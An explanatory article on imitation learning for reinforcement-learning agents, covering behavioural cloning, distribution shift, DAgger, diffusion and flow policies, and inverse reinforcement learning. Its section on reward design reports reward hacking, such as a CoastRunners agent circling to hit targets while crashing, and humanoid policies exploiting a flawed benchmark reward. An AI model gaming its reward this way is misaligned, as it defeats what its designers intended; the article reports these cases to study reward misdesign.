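# Imitation Learning: Demonstrations as Supervision for Reinforcement Learning Agents

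## Learning from demonstrations and learning from reward

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train an agent to act by copying behaviour from a source that can already perform the task. The agent may be a robot, a car, a game-playing program or a language model. Early work copied people, but *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines the source more broadly as one or more proficient agents, human or otherwise, that supply data about their behaviour. Imitation learning is also called "learning from demonstration" or "apprenticeship learning". The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a numerical reward. Imitation appeals to engineers because people can easily demonstrate many tasks, such as driving, that they find hard to program (Bagnell,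 2015, *An Invitation to Imitation*).

Most papers call the source of the behaviour the "expert", but "demonstrator" is safer because the source need not have expert knowledge, as *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) points out.

### The decision problem

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a program to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. The kart moves at a fixed speed. Five times a second, the program receives the current picture, shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, and outputs a joystick position between −1 and 1. If the kart falls off the track, the game puts it back in the middle. One lap takes about 1,000 decisions, or a little over three minutes.

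The kart's situation at one moment is the *state*, written s, and the joystick position is the *action*, a. The picture is only an observation of the state because it leaves things out, which matters when the demonstrator has access to some of what is missing. The game determines the next state, possibly with some randomness. The standard model, a Markov decision process, assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

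A *policy*, π, gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions, and the number of decisions in one run is the *horizon*, H. For one lap H is about 1,000. A *reward* r(s, a) scores each step, and the value of a policy is the total reward it collects on average:

J(π) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H) ]

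Suppose the reward is −1 for a step that sends the kart off the track and 0 for any other. A policy that falls off three times a lap on average has J(π) = −3. If the demonstrator's policy, π_E, never falls off, the *imitation gap* J(π_E) − J(π) is 3. In papers with roots in control theory, the objective is often to minimise a cost, which is the reward with its sign reversed.

### Why reward is difficult to learn from

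Reinforcement learning from scratch begins with a random policy. The program runs the policy, records states, actions and rewards, estimates which actions led to more reward, and makes those actions more likely. It then repeats these steps with the new policy. The program receives a score for the steering it tried but is never given the correct steering for a given picture, so it has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2011) describes a common rule for exploring, which is to act at random a small fraction of the time and to shrink that fraction as training goes on.

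Exploration can take a very long time when reward is rare. Suppose the only reward comes at the end of a lap without a fall, and a random policy has a 99% chance of staying on the track at each decision. It would complete a lap about once in 23,000 attempts. Every attempt before the first success scores zero, so the scores can't be used to rank one kind of steering above another.

The obvious remedy is to add rewards along the way, for instance for staying near the middle of the track. Researchers call this reward shaping, and it is a common source of problems. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and judged that 13 of them rewarded hints about how to drive, such as keeping to the lane centre or not changing lanes, as well as outcomes. Such hints can do harm. For example, a penalty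 for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Designing a driving reward is hard even without hints, because it has to combine progress, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear and passenger comfort into one number. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether one such reward serves the people affected better than another.

The best-known failure comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players are meant to finish the race but get points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that a trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The agent crashed into other boats and repeatedly caught fire, but scored on average 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) used the same case to illustrate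 that extra rewards added for shaping can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". This means that the designer assigns each state a fixed score and gives the agent the difference between the scores of successive states as a reward, so going round in a circle adds no reward overall.

Ten years later, language models can write the reward code, but the difficulty remains. Researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh compared systems that do this in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026). In one run, a language model wrote eight rewards for a simulated robot arm that had to press a button, and the system trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never succeeded. Among 67 policies trained on simulated humanoid tasks, nine exceeded 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged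 all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both from the research team, so their ratings alone would be weak evidence. But the team also wrote two policies by hand that earned a comparable reward by hopping backwards or rocking in place, which shows that the reward itself is flawed.

### Demonstrations as supervision from outside

A demonstration shows which action a competent demonstrator took in a given state, which a reward does not. The imitator doesn't have to find that action by trial and error, and nobody has to specify what makes it good. However, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that most imitation learning methods aim to match the demonstrator and have no mechanism for surpassing it.

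A demonstration shows the agent which actions to take. With ratings and preferences, a person instead scores the agent's own attempts or picks the better of two. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) treats this evaluation as a reward signal, which leaves the agent to find good actions for itself.

The demonstrator in the kart game was a person, but for Super Mario Bros., Ross and colleagues used a planning program that had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate exactly what each future action would do. The imitator received only features of the picture. Researchers call the planner's advantage *privileged information*. It is one of the main reasons for copying a program, because the planner is slow or needs data that will be missing in use, while the trained imitator is quick and works from what its sensors provide. However, *Imitation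 Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) compared planners with and without full knowledge of the future and found that demonstrations from the fully informed planners covered a narrower set of situations.

A third kind of demonstrator is another trained model. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, used trained neural networks as demonstrators for simulated robots, and *InterPReT* (2026) cites work that replaces the human teacher with a language model. This resembles knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns from a large one. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish the two by what the learner receives. At a crossroads, an imitator gets the demonstrator's choice, such as "turn right", while a distilled network gets the teacher's whole probability distribution, such as 80% right and 20% left.

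Demonstrators can provide supervision in several forms. The simplest is a set of recorded state-action pairs, and training on that set alone is called behavioural cloning. In a more demanding form, the imitator stays in control while the demonstrator states, on request, what it would have done in each state the imitator reaches.

Both forms treat every disagreement with the demonstrator as equally bad, which Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, saw as a defect. They imagine a car near the edge of a cliff. Once the car has gone over, the demonstrator just holds the wheel straight, which is easy to copy, so a policy that drives off at once could agree with the demonstrator very well. Their remedy is to train on the long-run cost of actions. The imitator drives until a random moment and tries an action, and the demonstrator then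 takes over until the end of the run. The total cost from that moment on becomes the training signal for that action, so going over the cliff now has a high cost. However, the measured costs depend on the demonstrator's skill. If the demonstrator can manage a narrow cliff road and the imitator cannot, that road will have a low measured cost, and the imitator may learn to take it and fall.

Sometimes only the states are available, as in a video that shows where the kart went but not how the player held the joystick. The imitator must then work out which actions would produce the same changes. Gavenski and colleagues accept this handicap because recordings that include the actions are rare and costly to make. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (2019) considers a case in which the demonstrator takes over for one step on request and the imitator sees only the resulting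 state.

### Distribution shift

Suppose a person drives a kart for twenty clean laps and a program fits a steering rule to the recording. The person seldom strays from the middle of the track, so nearly all the recorded pictures look alike. The fitted rule makes small errors. When one of them carries the kart slightly to the left, the next picture resembles few in the recording, so the rule's output is closer to a guess and its next error tends to be larger. Soon the kart is at the edge of the track, and the recording contains almost no examples of steering back.

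*Distribution shift* is this difference between the states in the training data and the states the imitator meets when it acts. *Compounding error* is the resulting growth of small mistakes. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) attributes the problem to a feedback loop, in which each action helps to determine the next input. Ordinary supervised learning has no such loop, because mislabeling one photograph does not change the next one.

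Bagnell reports that the cloned policy fell off the floating track three or four times a lap, and he considers the familiar explanations. The policy was not overfitting, because it predicted the person's steering almost as well on recordings it had not trained on. Nor was it too simple. More laps did not help either because, as Ross and colleagues observed, the laps were all very similar and showed no recoveries. They then let the policy drive and had the person label the states it reached. With the same kind of linear policy and one lap of data per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. Since the two procedures differed in where the labelled states came from, this is very strong evidence that the original policy fell because its training data lacked the states it reached when driving.

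The same fault took a different form in Mario. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings never showed Mario standing right up against one, and the cloned Mario often got stuck there. Besides distribution shift, *InterPReT* lists two other difficulties: policies that rely on irrelevant features and demonstrators who make mistakes.

### Three costs

Claims that one method "needs less data" than another often run together quantities that have little to do with each other. Three need separate accounts:

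- *Demonstrations*: decisions that the demonstrator made and recorded in the ordinary course of the task.
- *Demonstrator queries*: requests for the demonstrator's action in a particular state.
- *Environment steps*: actions that the learner itself takes, in the world or in a simulator.

The kart example shows how far apart they can be. The first two rows below follow from the setup of Ross and colleagues, in which the person drove the first lap and the imitator drove the later ones. The third row is only an illustration, and uses the million-step budget that the button-pressing robot arm had for each reward.

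| Way of training the kart | Demonstrations | Queries | Environment steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning twenty recorded laps | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Fifteen rounds of one lap, with corrections | 1,000 | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

A million steps is about 1,000 laps, or 56 hours of driving at the game's normal speed. That much driving is trivial in a fast simulator but not on a real vehicle, where attempts use up time, equipment and energy, and often need people to supervise them and reset the scene (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026, *Physical AI*).

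Queries usually cost more than recordings. Li and Zhang set the cost of one recorded state-action pair at 1 and the cost of one query at C, where C is at least 1 and depends on the application. N recorded runs of H steps each and M queries then cost H·N + C·M in total. For the kart, cloning costs 20,000 and the corrections cost 1,000 + 14,000·C, so the corrections cost more once C passes about 1.4. But costs are comparable only at equal performance, and no number of recorded laps brought the cloned kart to the same standard. The formula also leaves out environment steps, which is reasonable for a simulator but not for a real car.

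C depends on who answers the queries. Zare, Kebria and colleagues (2023) report in *A Survey of Imitation Learning* that frequent queries tire people, who then answer late or incorrectly. Li and Zhang acknowledge that a person who takes over for a short stretch may give corrections with less effort than one who labels isolated states. A planner does not tire, but its computing time counts toward C. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation*, interactive querying more than doubled the training time with one of the planners.

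Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations and then optimises it, can work without queries but takes many environment steps. Learning from long-run costs uses a lot of almost every resource. If the handover comes at a random point in the lap, the imitator drives about 500 steps and the demonstrator about 500 more to produce one cost estimate for one action.

### Two questions of safety

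Gao and colleagues define safety as keeping risks within stated limits "during learning and operation". This covers two questions, how much harm occurs while the agent learns and how the finished policy behaves, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

A kart-driving program trained by cloning never falls off the track during training, because it doesn't drive until training is over. Afterwards it falls three or four times a lap. With corrections, the early policies drive badly while a person labels their mistakes, and the final policy stays on the track. Only the final policy's driving matters in a video game, but on a public road the early laps could kill someone. Zare and colleagues warn that distribution shift is especially dangerous in a finished driving policy, and that methods that learn by repeated interaction can be unsafe during training for cars and aircraft.

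Simulation removes most of the physical danger from training, but it does not by itself make the finished policy safe. In the reward-design study, one policy controlled a simulated robot that scratches a patient's itch. It scored well on its benchmark, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The same policy would be dangerous on a real robot.

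A safeguard may likewise address only one of the questions. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021), a car learned to race from a planning controller, by the same method of corrections as the kart. A separate program, the safety filter, checked each steering command and replaced any that would have taken the car off the track. The filter protects the car while it learns, but only a run with the filter switched off can show whether the finished policy could stay on the track without it.

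## Methods that copy the demonstrator's actions

### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. The dataset consists of n pairs (s₁, a₁), …, (s_n, a_n), each containing a state the demonstrator was in and the action it took there. With N recorded runs of H decisions, n is N·H. The policy π_θ is usually a neural network with adjustable weights θ, and training looks for the weights that minimise the average negative log-likelihood:

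L(θ) = −(1/n) · [ log π_θ(a₁ | s₁) + … + log π_θ(a_n | s_n) ]

If the policy gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.9, that pair adds about 0.1 to the sum in brackets once the sign is reversed. At a probability of 0.01 it adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes increase the loss much more. The training program takes a small random batch of pairs, calculates how the loss changes with each weight, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The finished policy takes in the current state, outputs an action, and repeats this in the next state.

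Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, note that with unlimited data this is equivalent to minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the demonstrator's choices and the policy's. The divergence is averaged only over the demonstrator's states, so the loss does not directly constrain what the policy does in other states. This leaves the policy vulnerable to distribution shift.

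For a continuous action such as steering, the simplest policy outputs one number, μ(s), and training minimises the squared error (μ(s) − a)². This is the log-likelihood loss for a bell curve of fixed width centred on μ(s). Ross and colleagues fitted the kart's linear policy this way, with a small penalty on large weights.

### ALVINN

An early example on a real vehicle is ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. The version in Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988) learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the curve that would bring the van back to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. The network's 45 output units for steering represented directions from sharp left to sharp right, and the van followed the most active one. It drove at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wood. Generating the pictures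 took about six hours of computing, and a network trained on gently curving artificial roads drove badly when it reached a sharp bend on a real road.

In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau therefore switched to training the network to copy a human driver, but saw two dangers. A person keeps to the middle of the road, so the network would never see how to return there after drifting away. On a long straight stretch, the network would also receive so many similar images that it would forget how to take bends.

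To address the first danger, a program faked the missing states. It made 14 altered copies of each camera picture, showing the road as it would look from up to 1.75 metres further left or right, in steps of 0.25 metres. It shifted nearby objects more than distant ones to preserve perspective, and adjusted the driver's steering direction to allow for the displacement. To deal with repetition, the program kept a store of 200 pictures. Each new picture and its 14 copies replaced 15 old ones. Ten were those for which the network's predictions were already most accurate, and five were chosen at random. The random replacements stopped the store from filling with the driver's occasional mistakes.

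To train the network, a person drove the van at 4 miles per hour for about five minutes. The network could then drive parts of the road that were not used in training, at up to the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour. Pomerleau reports no run without the shifted pictures, so it is unclear how much they helped, but the reasoning behind them is sound and the kart experiment later supported it.

This way of making up corrections depends on geometry. On a road, a program can calculate what the camera would see from half a metre to the left and how the driver should respond. Nobody has such a formula for a robot prying the lid off a cup. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) observe in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* that earlier methods for making up corrections worked only with simple, low-dimensional states or for particular tasks such as grasping. Another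 option is to disturb the demonstrator's movements so that the recordings include recoveries, but in delicate work the disturbance can ruin the task.

### When more than one action is right

ALVINN also had trouble at forks in the road. The network could produce two very different directions, one for each branch, and the steering often swung back and forth between them. Forks are a worse problem for a policy that outputs a single number, because it can't represent both directions.

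Suppose a box stands in the kart's path. In 100 recorded approaches, all from practically the same picture, the driver steers left (−0.5) in 50 and right (+0.5) in the other 50. If the policy outputs a, its average squared error is

½(a + 0.5)² + ½(a − 0.5)² = a² + 0.25

The error is lowest, at 0.25, when a = 0, which drives the kart straight into the box. Always steering left is safe but has an error of 0.5. More recordings in the same proportions give the same result. If 70 of the 100 approaches go left, the best fit is −0.2, which may still be too little steering to clear the box.

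The log-likelihood loss doesn't require this. A policy that can put half its probability on each side fits the recordings as well as any policy could, so the remedy is a more flexible kind of output. One option is a mixture, in which the network outputs several bell curves and a weight for each, though the designer has to decide how many curves to allow. Another is to divide the range of actions into bins and predict a probability for each bin, much as a language model does for each possible next word. *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that coarse bins lose fine differences between actions and make the movement jerky.

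Diffusion models, which became popular as image generators, can produce an action by removing noise in steps. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied them to robots. The program adds a random amount of noise to a recorded action and trains a network to predict that noise from the noisy action, the noise level and the camera image. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the predicted noise, usually adding a little fresh noise each time, until a clean action is left.

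The network still minimises a squared error, so it predicts an average, but the noisy action narrows down which original actions it averages over. In the box example, suppose the noisy steering value is −0.3. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the original could almost as easily have been +0.5 as −0.5, and the average of the possible originals is about −0.07. If the standard deviation is only 0.2, the original was almost certainly −0.5, so the average is also about −0.5. The early steps nudge the action slightly towards one side and the later steps settle it there. Which side it ends up on depends on the random numbers.

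A flow model works similarly, with a network that predicts a direction of travel. During training, the program draws a random value z, takes a recorded action a, and picks a point on the line between them, x_t = t·a + (1 − t)·z, where t lies between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict the direction a − z from x_t, t and the picture. To act, the policy starts at a random z and follows the predicted direction in small steps until t reaches 1. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) used nine steps.

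Chi and colleagues reported that diffusion beat earlier methods by an average of 46.9% across 15 tasks, and named its ability to represent several valid actions as a key advantage. Later experiments make that explanation doubtful for most of the standard tests. Pan and colleagues compared flow models with plain regression on 28 benchmarks, using the same network designs for both. Flow was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mainly ones that demand high precision.

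Pan and colleagues also averaged 64 of the flow model's sampled actions before each move, which should work very badly if some go left and others right. In Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block and can often go round it either way, success only fell from 97% to 95%. On a tool-hanging task, it fell from 80% to 76%. Datres and colleagues estimated the number of distinct valid behaviours per state in the demonstrations for five standard simulated benchmarks, and every estimate was between 1.0 and about 1.2. Pan and colleagues suggest that the recordings are too sparse for conflicts to appear, because observations vary in so many ways that two nearly identical ones with opposite actions are rare.

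When the data do contain both choices, averaging them can make a policy fail completely. Datres and colleagues built four navigation tasks with between 2 and 16 valid routes, and regression never succeeded on any. It also scored 0% on a real surgical robot that could grasp a piece of tissue in either of two ways. One of the more flexible models learned only one of the two grasps and still succeeded 85% of the time, so a policy can work well after learning just one of the valid actions.

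Flow models' advantage on the precise tasks seems to come mostly from handling distribution shift, rather than from avoiding averaging. Pan and colleagues built a simpler policy that refines its action just once, trains with added noise, and always gives the same output for the same input. It can't represent two choices, yet it essentially matched the flow models. All three kinds of policy, including regression, had the same error on held-out demonstrations, but in unfamiliar states the simpler policy and the flow models produced more plausible actions than regression did. Error on held-out demonstrations is therefore a poor way to choose between cloned policies.

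Being able to represent conflicting choices can make a policy's behavior inconsistent. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) reports this problem in a basic diffusion policy for city driving that could represent both left and right decisions. To fix it, the paper proposes adding an ordinary regression output during training and removing it afterwards.

### Predicting a block of actions

A policy that chooses at random between left and right can switch sides at the next decision. If the picture hardly changes over five decisions and each choice is an independent coin toss, the kart goes the same way all five times only one time in 16. Predicting several actions at once avoids this, because a single choice covers all of them.

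Blocks also reduce the number of decisions in a task. The robot arms that Zhao and colleagues used take 50 commands a second, so a task of 8 to 14 seconds needs 400 to 700 decisions if the policy chooses one command at a time. With blocks of 100 commands, it needs four to seven, so one error has fewer chances to affect the next input. The average success rate across two simulated tasks, each with human and with scripted demonstrations, rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with blocks of 100. Two older methods showed a similar trend when the team added blocks to them.

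Predicting actions in blocks also helps with pauses. People often stop for a moment before a delicate movement, so the recording pairs a motionless scene with the action "stay still". A policy that predicts one action at a time can learn to stay still in that scene forever. A long enough block includes the end of the pause, so the policy also learns to start moving again.

Carrying out commands in blocks makes the robot slower to react. At 50 commands a second, a robot that carries out a block of 100 goes two seconds without using new camera images. Success rates fell slightly with blocks of 200 and 400, which Zhao and colleagues attributed partly to the robot's failure to react. As a compromise, Chi and colleagues predicted a longer block but carried out only the first part before predicting again. Carrying out eight steps at a time worked best on most of their tasks.

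Zhao and colleagues instead predicted a new block of actions at every step and averaged all the predictions for the current step, giving the oldest the most weight. Averaging could in principle bring back the collision with the box if one block goes left and the next goes right. Their policy reduces this risk by fixing its random input at zero when it acts, so the same observation always produces the same block.

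Policies that choose at random can still switch their choice from one block to the next. To prevent this, Lei and colleagues use a small classifier to pick the most probable type of movement and a second network to fill in the details. Their policy averaged 72% success on 18 simulated tasks, compared with 51% for the best earlier methods they tested.

### DAgger

Better outputs and longer blocks make a cloned policy less likely to drift, but its data still come only from states the demonstrator reached. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, changes the data. It is the method of corrections that kept the kart on its floating track. Ross and colleagues define it as follows, where π̂ᵢ is the imitator's policy in round i:

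1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π̂₁.
2. In round i, form the mixed policy πᵢ = βᵢ·π_E + (1 − βᵢ)·π̂ᵢ. At each decision the demonstrator's action takes effect with probability βᵢ, and otherwise the imitator's does.
3. Run πᵢ for one or more trajectories and record every state it visits.
4. Get the demonstrator's action for each of those states, including the ones where the imitator was in control.
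5. Add the labelled states to D and keep all the earlier ones.
6. Train the next policy, π̂ᵢ₊₁, on the whole of D by supervised learning.
7. After N rounds, return whichever policy does best in validation.

The mixing parameter β sets how often the demonstrator, rather than the imitator, is in control during data collection, but the demonstrator always provides the labels. Usually β₁ is 1, so the first round is an ordinary demonstration and the first trained policy is a behavioural clone. The simplest schedule sets β to 0 for every later round. Another multiplies β by a constant after each round. With a constant of 0.5, the demonstrator controls half of the decisions in the second round and a quarter in the third. Some mixing can be useful because early policies make many mistakes and reach states that later policies will never visit. But the average of β over all rounds has to approach zero,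 or the imitator would keep training on states that it reaches only with the demonstrator's help.

Line 6 uses all the data because the imitator needs one policy that works in every kind of state met so far. If it trained only on the latest lap, which might be mostly recoveries, it could get worse at ordinary driving. Under suitable assumptions, DAgger's performance shortfall relative to the demonstrator grows in proportion to the horizon, while cloning's can grow with the square of the horizon.

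In the kart test, β was 0 after the first round. DAgger's policy had stopped falling by round 15, but the policy from SMILe, an earlier method by two of the same researchers, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. SMILe also collects the demonstrator's labels along the imitator's own path, but its final policy switches at random among all the policies it has trained, some of which are poor. Performance therefore depended on how the method turned the labels into a policy, as well as on which states were labeled.

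For Super Mario Bros., each of 20 rounds added 5,000 data points. The score was the average distance Mario covered in a stage about 4,250 units long. Cloning's score levelled off early because more recordings of the planner did not help when Mario was stuck against an obstacle. With DAgger, the imitator ran into obstacles during its own play, and the planner's labels for those moments taught it to get free.

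Mixing in some of the planner's actions helped slightly here. Halving β each round gave a score of 3,030, compared with 2,980 when the imitator took full control after the first round. Ross and colleagues suspect that in the second case the early data held too many examples of Mario stuck in one place, while an occasional action from the planner freed him to reach new situations. But keeping the planner involved for much longer slowed learning considerably. Even the best score is only about 70% of the length of an average stage.

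### Labelling without control

In Mario, a planner supplied about 100,000 labels using only computing time. DAgger is much harder when a person has to supply the labels. In the kart game, labelling 19 laps takes about an hour at normal speed. A person labelling live has to move a joystick that has no effect on the kart. Drivers normally turn a little, see the result and adjust. Without that feedback, the labels may differ from what the person would do when driving.

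Asking a person to label the correct actions can be close to impossible on a robot. The arms that Zhao and colleagues built need 14 joint positions for each command, 50 times a second, and a person produces these by physically moving a smaller pair of arms. It is hard to see how anyone could do that accurately for a robot moving on its own. Zhao and colleagues call such labelling "time-consuming and unnatural", which was one of their reasons for using blocks of actions.

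Most current human versions of DAgger therefore drop the silent labelling. As *TILDE* (2026) describes them, a person watches the robot and takes control when it needs correcting, and the recorded recovery goes into the dataset. *DeMaVLA* (2026) uses this approach on real robots that fold clothes, adding the corrections to the training set after each round and training the final policy on the data from all rounds. The person should have to step in less often as the policy improves, so the rate of intervention helps the team decide whether another round is worthwhile. These corrections are ordinary demonstrations that start from the imitator's mistakes, but the moments just before the takeover, when the robot was already going wrong, may get no label.

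Recent evidence still supports the original idea that the source of the states matters more than the amount of data. *DreamVLA* (2026) tested it on a simulated humanoid robot with four tasks, and compared three rounds of DAgger with an equal number of plain demonstrations:

| Training data | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 trajectories, before any DAgger | 0% | 51% | 59% | 0% |
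| 800 trajectories, plain demonstrations only | 0% | 54% | 57% | 0% |
| 800 trajectories, after three DAgger rounds | 54% | 60% | 69% | 18% |

On the first and last tasks, four times as many plain demonstrations still produced no successes. On the other two, the cloned policy already succeeded more than half the time. DAgger raised the success rate on those tasks by about ten percentage points, while the extra demonstrations made almost no difference.

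## Methods that infer the goal or match the outcome

A cloned policy learns what the demonstrator did in each state, but not the demonstrator's goal. If the kart's track changes, the copied steering may be useless, but the goal of finishing a lap without falling off still applies. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover that goal as a reward function and then optimises it. Adversarial imitation, which grew out of this idea, trains a policy until its behaviour over whole runs resembles the demonstrator's.

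### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They began by working out which rewards make a given policy optimal. Let R list the reward of every state, and let P_a hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay. If a₁ stands for whatever the demonstrator does in each state, then the policy is optimal exactly when every other action a satisfies the following condition, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains:

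(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

Multiplying the rewards by the inverse matrix gives the long-run value of each state under the demonstrator's policy. The first bracket compares where the demonstrator's action leads with where action a leads. The condition therefore means that no other action leads, on average, to a better next state.

A demonstrator's policy can be optimal under many different rewards. Consider a kart with two states, track and grass, in which it can either stay or switch. The demonstrator stays on the track and switches back to it from the grass. Let x be the reward for a step on the track, y the reward for a step on the grass, and γ the discount factor. Under this policy, the long-run value of the track is x/(1 − γ), and that of the grass is y + γx/(1 − γ). The difference is x − y, so the policy is optimal whenever x is at least as large as y. This includes track and grass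 rewards of 1 and 0, 0 and −1, or 0 and −100. It also includes 0 and 0, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero.

More recordings of the same behaviour would not narrow down the possible reward functions, and the differences between them matter in a new setting. If a short cut over one step of grass brings an extra reward of 10, the kart should take it when the penalty for grass is 1, but not when the penalty is 100.

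Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by favouring rewards that make the demonstrator's action better than the next-best action by a wide margin, and by penalising large rewards so that most states would get none. If x and y must lie between −1 and 1, the preference for a wide margin gives 1 for the track and −1 for the grass. That is a reasonable guess, but the demonstrator's behaviour fits 1 and 0 equally well.

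### Apprenticeship learning

An imitator may not need the true reward in order to perform well. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

For a car, one feature might be 1 during a collision and 0 otherwise, and another might be 1 in the right-hand lane. The designer chooses the features, but the weights w are unknown. The *feature expectations* of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average:

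μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

The weights are the same at every step, so the value of a policy is simply w·μ(π). The recordings give an estimate of the demonstrator's feature expectations, μ_E, and the algorithm looks for policies that match them:

1. Start with any policy and estimate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with a vector length of at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
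3. If the margin is no more than a small number ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

In each round, the program looks for a reward that would expose the imitator's shortcomings and then trains a policy on it. When it stops, some mixture of the policies on the list has feature expectations within ε of the demonstrator's. To use the mixture, the imitator picks one policy at random at the start of each run. For the true weights w*, whose length is also at most 1, the imitation gap then satisfies

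|w*·μ_E − w*·μ(π)| ≤ ‖w*‖ · ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖ ≤ ε

The gap is small whatever the true weights are, so the program does not have to identify them. The number of demonstrations the proof requires grows with the number of features, not the number of states. This number is still very cautious. With 15 features, it takes about 19,000 demonstrations to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a gap below a tenth of the largest possible value.

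Abbeel and Ng used a driving simulator with 15 features, in which the car travelled faster than all the others and could steer into any of three lanes or off the road on either side. One of the two researchers gave a single two-minute demonstration of each of five driving styles, including a "nice" one that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. After 30 rounds, they picked a policy for each style by inspection. Each policy reproduced its style, so the method evidently copies harmful aims as readily as good ones. The weight on collisions was −0.08 for the nice style and +0.23 for the nasty one.

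On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, apprenticeship learning also needed far fewer demonstrations than copying the demonstrator's actions directly. But the comparison favored apprenticeship learning, because it could plan with an exact model of how each move worked, while the copying methods had only the demonstrations.

The guarantee depends on the true reward being a weighted sum of the features. Suppose the only feature is speed, and the demonstrator always drives at 50. A mixture that drives at 20 on half its runs and 80 on the other half has the same average speed, but it is a much worse driver if the danger rises steeply with speed. If the true reward differs slightly from a weighted sum of the features, the extra loss is proportional to the difference.

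### The helicopter

Abbeel, Ng and colleagues later applied apprenticeship learning to a radio-controlled helicopter. Random exploration would almost certainly crash it on the first attempt, as The Gradient points out, so they used a pilot's flights to learn how the helicopter responds to its controls. The procedure fits a model to the recorded flights, finds the best policy for that model, and tests that policy on the real helicopter. If the policy performs much worse than the pilot, the new flight is added to the data and the process repeats. Every test uses the best policy found so far, so the helicopter never tries actions at random.

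In the helicopter work, demonstrations are mainly used to learn the dynamics, which inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes are known. In 2006, the pilot's flights also helped the team choose the reward, and the helicopter then completed flips, rolls and two kinds of fast sideways circle by itself. A later version combined several imperfect flights of the same manoeuvre to estimate what the pilot had intended, and often flew it better than the pilot.

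### The maximum-entropy model

Matching features leaves a choice among many policies, and Abbeel and Ng gave no rule for making it. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the most random behaviour that still matches the demonstrator's feature counts, because anything less random would express a preference that the data do not support. If f_ζ is the sum of the features along a path ζ and the outcome of each action is certain, this rule leads to

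P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ)

where θ holds the reward weights and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and a route whose reward is higher by 2 is about 7.4 times as likely. The model therefore allows for a demonstrator who usually makes good choices but sometimes makes poor ones.

Training raises the probability of the recorded paths. The gradient is the demonstrator's average feature counts minus the model's predicted counts. If real drivers make fewer left turns than predicted, the weight on left turns goes down. Training ends when the two sets of counts agree.

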